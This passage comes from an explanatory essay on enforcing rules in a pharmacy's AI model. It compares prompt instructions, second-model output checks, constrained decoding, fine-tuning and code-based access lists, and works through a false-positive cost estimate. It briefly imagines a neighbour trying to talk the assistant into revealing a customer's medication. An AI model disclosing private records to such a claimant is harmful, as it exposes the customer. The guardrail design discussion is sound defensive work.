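Baracaldo accepts this for fuzzy rules, so the disagreement is about strict rules that a deployer puts in a prompt for convenience. A prompt costs little and takes minutes to edit, whereas new code has to be written and tested by a programmer. For a rule about tone or headings, an occasional failure may be a smaller problem than that extra work. The argument is much weaker for a production database, where one failure can cost more than years of programming.

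External checks also block some acceptable answers. Suppose the pharmacy's prompt leaves one dosing violation in 1,000 answers, and a second model catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 5% of clean answers. For every 1,000 answers, it blocks 0.9 violations and about 50 acceptable answers. The check is worthwhile only if a violation does more than about 55 times as much harm as a needless block, even before counting the cost of running it.

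### The pharmacy's three rules

Constrained decoding or a parser can enforce the strict format rule, so the prompt only has to explain the three fields clearly enough for the model to fill them in sensibly.

The dosing rule is fuzzy, so the pharmacy has to rely on a model's judgement. It can define dosing advice in the system prompt and also have a second model check only whether each finished reply goes beyond the medicine's label. If the second model flags a reply, the website can connect the customer to a pharmacist. A needless block takes a few minutes of the pharmacist's time, while bad dosing advice could put someone in hospital, so the check easily passes the 55-to-one test.

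Fine-tuning is less attractive here because the pharmacy would need many varied answers written by pharmacists, and a small set might teach the assistant to give everyone the same cautious reply. Code could block any reply that mentions more tablets than the label allows, but it would miss unsafe advice such as "one more won't hurt" and block safe advice such as "never take four".

The privacy rule has a strict part and a fuzzy part. If the pharmacy keeps a list of the people Ms Okafor has authorised, whether her neighbour may hear about her tablets is a strict question. The order lookup can check the list and return nothing to anyone else, even if the neighbour insists in the chat that she sent him.

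How much a permitted recipient needs to know is hard to define precisely. For routine deliveries, code can select the few fields a courier needs. When the assistant writes a message in its own words, the prompt can include an instruction to consider the recipient first, and a second model can check the draft. If both models make a mistake, the restricted lookup still limits the leak to one customer's record.
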